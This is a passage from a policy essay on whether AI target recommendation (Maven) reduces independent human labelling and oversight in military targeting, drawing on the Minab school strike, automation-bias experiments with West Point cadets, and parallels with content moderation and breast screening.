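Most of the available evidence points to more human labelling. The labelling budget has grown, and Melwood (2025), an organisation that supports people with disabilities, expects Sequoia to create up to 100 jobs for them in Virginia. Analysts also sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with help from computer vision, Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.

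However, analysts can examine more images in total while choosing fewer of them independently. Suppose they used to choose and examine 1,000 images a day and now examine 1,400, of which software picked out 1,000. They would now be choosing only 400 themselves. Automation is spreading at NGA, where models now handle large portions of image analysis, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

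NGA could find out whether this is happening. In 2024 it began a pilot scheme to accredit models for analysing imagery. The scheme examines how developers build and test their models, so examiners could ask each developer how many of its test labels were independent. Public descriptions of the scheme don't say whether examiners ask this.

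## Which civilian findings carry over to military targeting

Because little is public about how well analysts check Maven's output, much of the case for concern rests on studies of content moderators and doctors. Targeting resembles content moderation in some ways and medical screening in others.

| | Content moderation | Breast screening | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outside answer arrive later? | Rarely | Yes, from biopsies and later cancers | Often for what a strike hit, seldom for who a person was |
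| Can people audit unflagged cases at random? | Yes | Partly, since doctors won't biopsy healthy women | Yes for objects in images, hardly for people's roles |
| Number of cases | Billions of posts | Up to a few million women a year in a national programme | Thousands of targets in a campaign, but vastly more images |
| Share that are positive | Very low | Very low | Very low in raw images, high on a target list |
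| Do the rules change? | Often | Seldom | Seldom for objects, often for what forces may attack |
| Does an opponent adapt? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the people affected appeal? | Often | They can return with symptoms | Not before the strike |
| Can an error be undone? | Mostly | Sometimes | Not after a wrongful strike |

### What a strike shows afterwards

The closest military equivalent of a biopsy is damage assessment, in which analysts use images and other intelligence to judge what a strike hit. It is a weak check on whether the target was the right one. Suppose forces attack 1,000 buildings and assessors confirm that 950 were destroyed. They would report the same figure whether planners had misidentified ten of the buildings or a hundred.

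Inspecting a target after a strike is a more reliable check for equipment than for people. A burnt-out tank usually still looks like a tank, and troops who capture the ground can examine it. A picture of a ruined house doesn't show whether the man inside was fighting. Even if his role becomes known, that doesn't settle whether the attack was lawful, because lawfulness depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. Engineers who wanted to train a model on lawful and unlawful targets would have no equivalent of the biopsy that can confirm a label in medical imaging.

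Missed targets can be easier for an army to learn about than civilians it mistook for fighters. The army finds out about a missile launcher it missed when the launcher fires, much as a missed tumour eventually causes symptoms, but no equally reliable sign shows that it mistook a civilian for a fighter. If it corrected its models using only the evidence that reached it, it would therefore mostly teach them to find more targets. This is an inference from how the evidence arises, and nobody has measured it.

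Damage assessment may not be independent of the targeting software either. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), armed forces now use AI mainly for planning, targeting and evaluating the effects of attacks. If similar models help to choose a target and to assess the strike, an error in the targeting could be repeated in the assessment.

### The school in Minab

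On 28 February 2026, as the US war with Iran began, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The fullest account of the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

Reportedly, the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the military compound by about 2017. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

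A shortage of human labels did not cause this error. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. More analysts would not have helped if their notes had gone into the same system. The case is better evidence that people can mistake software for an independent check when it relies on the same old label they do.

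Even that conclusion is provisional. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If so, some of the people involved went ahead despite having reason to doubt the target, which is a different failure from trusting Maven too much.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a US missile. Learning why the strike happened took much longer. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military had put off its intelligence review.

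Journalists and a UN-backed mission investigated Minab because so many children died. A strike that wrongly killed one man in a car would attract far less attention. The errors that become known are therefore another set of selective labels, and counting them is a poor way to estimate the overall error rate.

### Auditing images and target lists

Analysts can label an image that no one reviewed at the time, just as moderators can label an unreviewed post. NGA could pick areas at random and have analysts mark the vehicles without seeing Maven's boxes, which would reveal some of the vehicles Maven missed. This would not work for people's roles, because looking at the image again doesn't show who belongs to an armed group.

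An audit of fixed sites would be cheaper. If 1% of the buildings in a target database had changed use, new images of 500 randomly chosen sites would show about five such buildings, with an over 99% chance of showing at least one. The audit would probably not have picked the Minab school, but it could have shown that the database contained other sites like it. Armed forces could also carry it out in peacetime, when they don't have to make decisions within minutes.

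Audits are much worse at proving that errors are very rare. Just Security reports that the monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days. If 17 of them, or 0.1%, were misidentified, investigators who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 36% chance of finding none. An error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most platforms, but 17 strikes on the wrong buildings could kill hundreds of people.

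The low error rate also makes the reviewers' job harder. Raw images contain few military objects, but most entries on a carefully prepared target list should be genuine, so a reviewer of the list has to catch rare mistakes. The radiologists at Karolinska caught a smaller share of cancers when cancers were rare, and a reviewer who has just approved 200 sound targets may likewise look less carefully at the next one.

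### Changing rules and adaptive opponents

The definition of a tank changes little from one war to the next, but commanders change which targets they will accept, how certain they must be and how much civilian harm they will risk, much as platforms revise their moderation policies.

Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, described operators approving its suggestions within seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites later reporting that this was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a model trained on those approvals would learn the commanders' threshold along with any facts about combatants, and would be a poor guide for an army that required more certainty.

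Moderation is also a better comparison than medical imaging for opponents who adapt, since tumours don't try to avoid detection. The ICRC warns that AI is especially prone to failure where opponents tamper with data or exploit its weaknesses (ICRC guidance on military AI). The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

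Spammers can post thousands of variations and immediately see which ones stay up. An army learns more slowly which decoys work, but a good decoy can fool both people and software. An analyst who had never seen Maven's output might still label an inflatable launcher as real. If the damage assessor also missed the mistake, the record would show a destroyed launcher, and the next model trained on it would learn to classify inflatable launchers as real. Labels made without seeing a model's output protect against copying its mistakes, but they can't replace ground truth when a decoy fools the labelers too.

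### Appeals and irreversible errors

In 2020, appeals let YouTube correct wrongful removals and gave it labels for some of its software's false alarms. Nobody tells people on a target list that they are on it, so they can't object. Relatives and survivors can complain afterwards, but only if they know whom to complain to.

The US military has also cut the staff who might have objected on civilians' behalf. Their teams map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said no team member reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

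Because a strike can't be reversed, armed forces can't use some of the methods civilian organisations use to learn. YouTube removed videos it was unsure about and restored many of them later. A court could release a few more defendants to find out whether they returned. But an army couldn't justify attacking sites it believed to be civilian to check whether its model had classified them correctly.

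Exercises are a better option because organisers know where they have put each vehicle, which gives them ground truth that nobody has in a war. They could randomly assign some teams to search with Maven and others to search without it, much as MASAI randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. But exercises are less realistic, since a truck on a training ground is easier to judge than one in a crowded city. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence, according to Just Security.

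If a slow review lets a missile launcher escape, the deaths it later causes matter as much as those from a mistaken strike. This weakens any argument for adding human checks without measuring whether they catch errors.

### If a person approves every strike

The main objection to applying the civilian findings is that people still decide every case in military targeting. A platform's software can remove a post without creating a human label, but if a person must approve every strike, faster targeting produces more human decisions. A Pentagon official said in a 2026 statement that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). On this view, 17,000 targets would mean at least 17,000 approvals, and the military would have more labels than ever.

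US policy doesn't guarantee continuous human oversight of targeting. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and that talk of a human in the "loop" implies continuous oversight that even some conventional weapons lack. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

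The policy is also changing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the text says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, so it does not endorse removing people entirely. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

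Monitoring would produce fewer human labels than approval, because someone who monitors a system records a decision only when they intervene. If engineers counted every strike that nobody stopped as correct, they would be treating the lack of intervention as a human label, much as a platform does when it trains on posts that its software removed and nobody appealed.

Congress may not close this gap. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Just Security describes the definition as including the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, which need not involve approving each target. The wording could still change because Congress has not finished negotiating the final bill (Defense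 Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*).

Even if a person approves every strike, the software selects the cases and usually shows the approver its answer, so the approvals meet neither condition for an independent label. The number of targets that analysts identify without the software could fall even if approvals increased tenfold.

One bill would partly address this. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three House members introduced in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). If the military stored the results, it would gain well-checked labels for the targets the software suggested, but not for those the software missed. The requirement would lapse after five years, when fewer analysts might have experience of working without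 AI.

Neither side can settle the argument by counting approvals and rejections, because the counts don't show how many wrong targets reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 suggested targets, all of them correctly. If they catch 90% of wrong targets, the list contained about 22 and they approved two. If they catch only 20%, it contained 100 and they approved 80. The organisers of an exercise could distinguish these cases by adding 50 targets they knew to be wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% would reject about 45 of them, while those who catch 20% would reject about ten.

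The military would also have to track, over several years, how many targets analysts identified before seeing any software output. If that number stayed stable or rose, the objection would hold for the supply of labels. If it fell while approvals rose, the civilian concern would apply even if a person approved every strike.

### Experiments with military decision aids

Kahn and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. They had seven or ten seconds for each image. After answering, they usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine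 countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the third row are shares of all the easier trials, although the advice was wrong in only about half of them. The adjusted estimates in the last row are more useful because they cover only trials with wrong advice. By these estimates, cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public between one time in six and one in five.

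The public's practice score was barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the study partly compares people who could do the task with people who couldn't. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the study can't show whether military training was the reason.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of 516 trials, but this seems to include many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. However, 516 is about the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, and anyone who didn't switch was counted as rejecting it.

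The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but it probably helped that they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, a safeguard the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* also used. Maven's users instead see a box already drawn around the object. The radiologists who saw a suggested rating with each mammogram did far worse than the cadets, though their task was also harder.

The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. These errors matter most when the software misses a vehicle.

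Claims about testing influenced the cadets more than whether the adviser was human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which is sensible if the claims are accurate. But people could trust a model that performed well in desert tests just as much in a jungle where it performs badly.

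In an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge of AI tended to reject its advice, while those with average knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much. Brief training could therefore lead some users to trust AI too much. Neither experiment tested serving officers who had used such software for months, and 55% of the cadets invited to the West Point study didn't complete it.

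### Fewer human errors or nominal review

People who expect AI to reduce mistakes can point to the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help, for example by comparing target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for people to review. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools says they have already found some anomalies.

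In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC wrote that decision-support systems may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them properly, but that people must determine whether an attack is lawful (ICRC). It is stricter about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and has called for binding rules that include a ban on those whose effects are unpredictable (ICRC, *The machines must not choose who dies*, 2026).

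Others expect human review to become a formality. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, questions whether merely having a person authorise an attack is much of a safeguard. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too much on computer models could displace the judgment needed for proportionality, the legal requirement to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

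Optimists and critics often have different uses in mind. The optimists' best examples involve software that flags possible problems with a target people have already chosen, which adds a check and prompts a new human decision, as the warnings in PRAIM's safety net do. The critics mostly describe people approving targets that software has suggested, which may replace a human search.

A system can do both jobs, and the first, rechecking targets, may also become unsafe. If staff know that software rechecks every target, they may stop checking for themselves, as some Central Command staff reportedly did even before Maven could recheck targets. Researchers could plant errors in target lists to test whether the added warnings catch more mistakes than reviewers miss by checking less carefully.

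### Grading the civilian findings

A civilian finding is likely to carry over to military targeting if targeting shares the conditions the finding depends on, and unlikely to otherwise. The grades below are judgments based on how each effect arises, because almost none of these effects has been measured in military work.

| Civilian finding | Evidence for it | Closest civilian case | Transfer to targeting |
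|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing only what a model selects hides its misses | Measured and mathematical | Moderation queues | Likely |
| People follow wrong suggestions | Measured in experiments | Mammography | Likely, but size unclear |
| People miss rare cases more often | Measured in experiments | Breast screening | Likely |
| Random audits find what software missed | Used in practice | Moderation | Likely for objects, unlikely for people's roles |
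| Fewer human checks let more wrong decisions through | Measured, but other things changed | YouTube in 2020 | Likely |
| Automation reduces the supply of human labels | Reported by companies | Moderation | Unclear |
| Working with AI weakens unaided skill | Measured, with conflicting results | Colonoscopy | Unclear |
| Reviewers widen a category when clear cases disappear | Measured in laboratory tasks | Moderation | Unclear |
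| Accepted false alarms corrupt the next model | Simulated | Hospital records | Unclear |
| Preventing an outcome misleads the next model | Simulated | Hospital predictions | Unlikely for object detection |
| Software can safely replace some human readings | Measured in a randomised trial | Breast screening | Unlikely |

It is unclear whether deskilling carries over to military targeting, because the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results and military units rotate staff. Rotation could limit the loss of skill, or it could leave nobody with experience of working without the software. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, a Senate bill described by Just Security, would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its personnel's performance and skills. That assessment could produce the first relevant measurements if it included tests with the software switched off.

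Reviewers could also start counting more things as threats when obvious threats become rare, as participants in Levari's experiments did when threatening faces became rare. If software identified all the tanks, analysts might begin to see hostile intent in ordinary trucks. But soldiers receive more training than laboratory participants, and written rules of engagement may keep their standards steady.

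Corrupted labels would spread only if the military trained new models on users' approvals, and it hasn't disclosed whether it does. Even if it does, engineers could keep the original training data and add independent labels, which limited the damage in the hospital simulations.

Preventing the predicted outcome should matter little for a model that detects objects, because destroying a tank doesn't change the fact that it was a tank, but it would matter for a model that predicted which people were about to attack. If soldiers killed everyone the model flagged, nobody could find out how many would not have attacked, and the absence of later attacks might make the model look accurate.

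MASAI's evidence that software can safely replace some readings in breast screening is the most reassuring civilian result and the least likely to carry over to targeting. It depended on random assignment, tissue samples and a cancer registry. Software might prove equally safe in targeting, but a military that cited breast screening as evidence would have none of these checks to support the claim.
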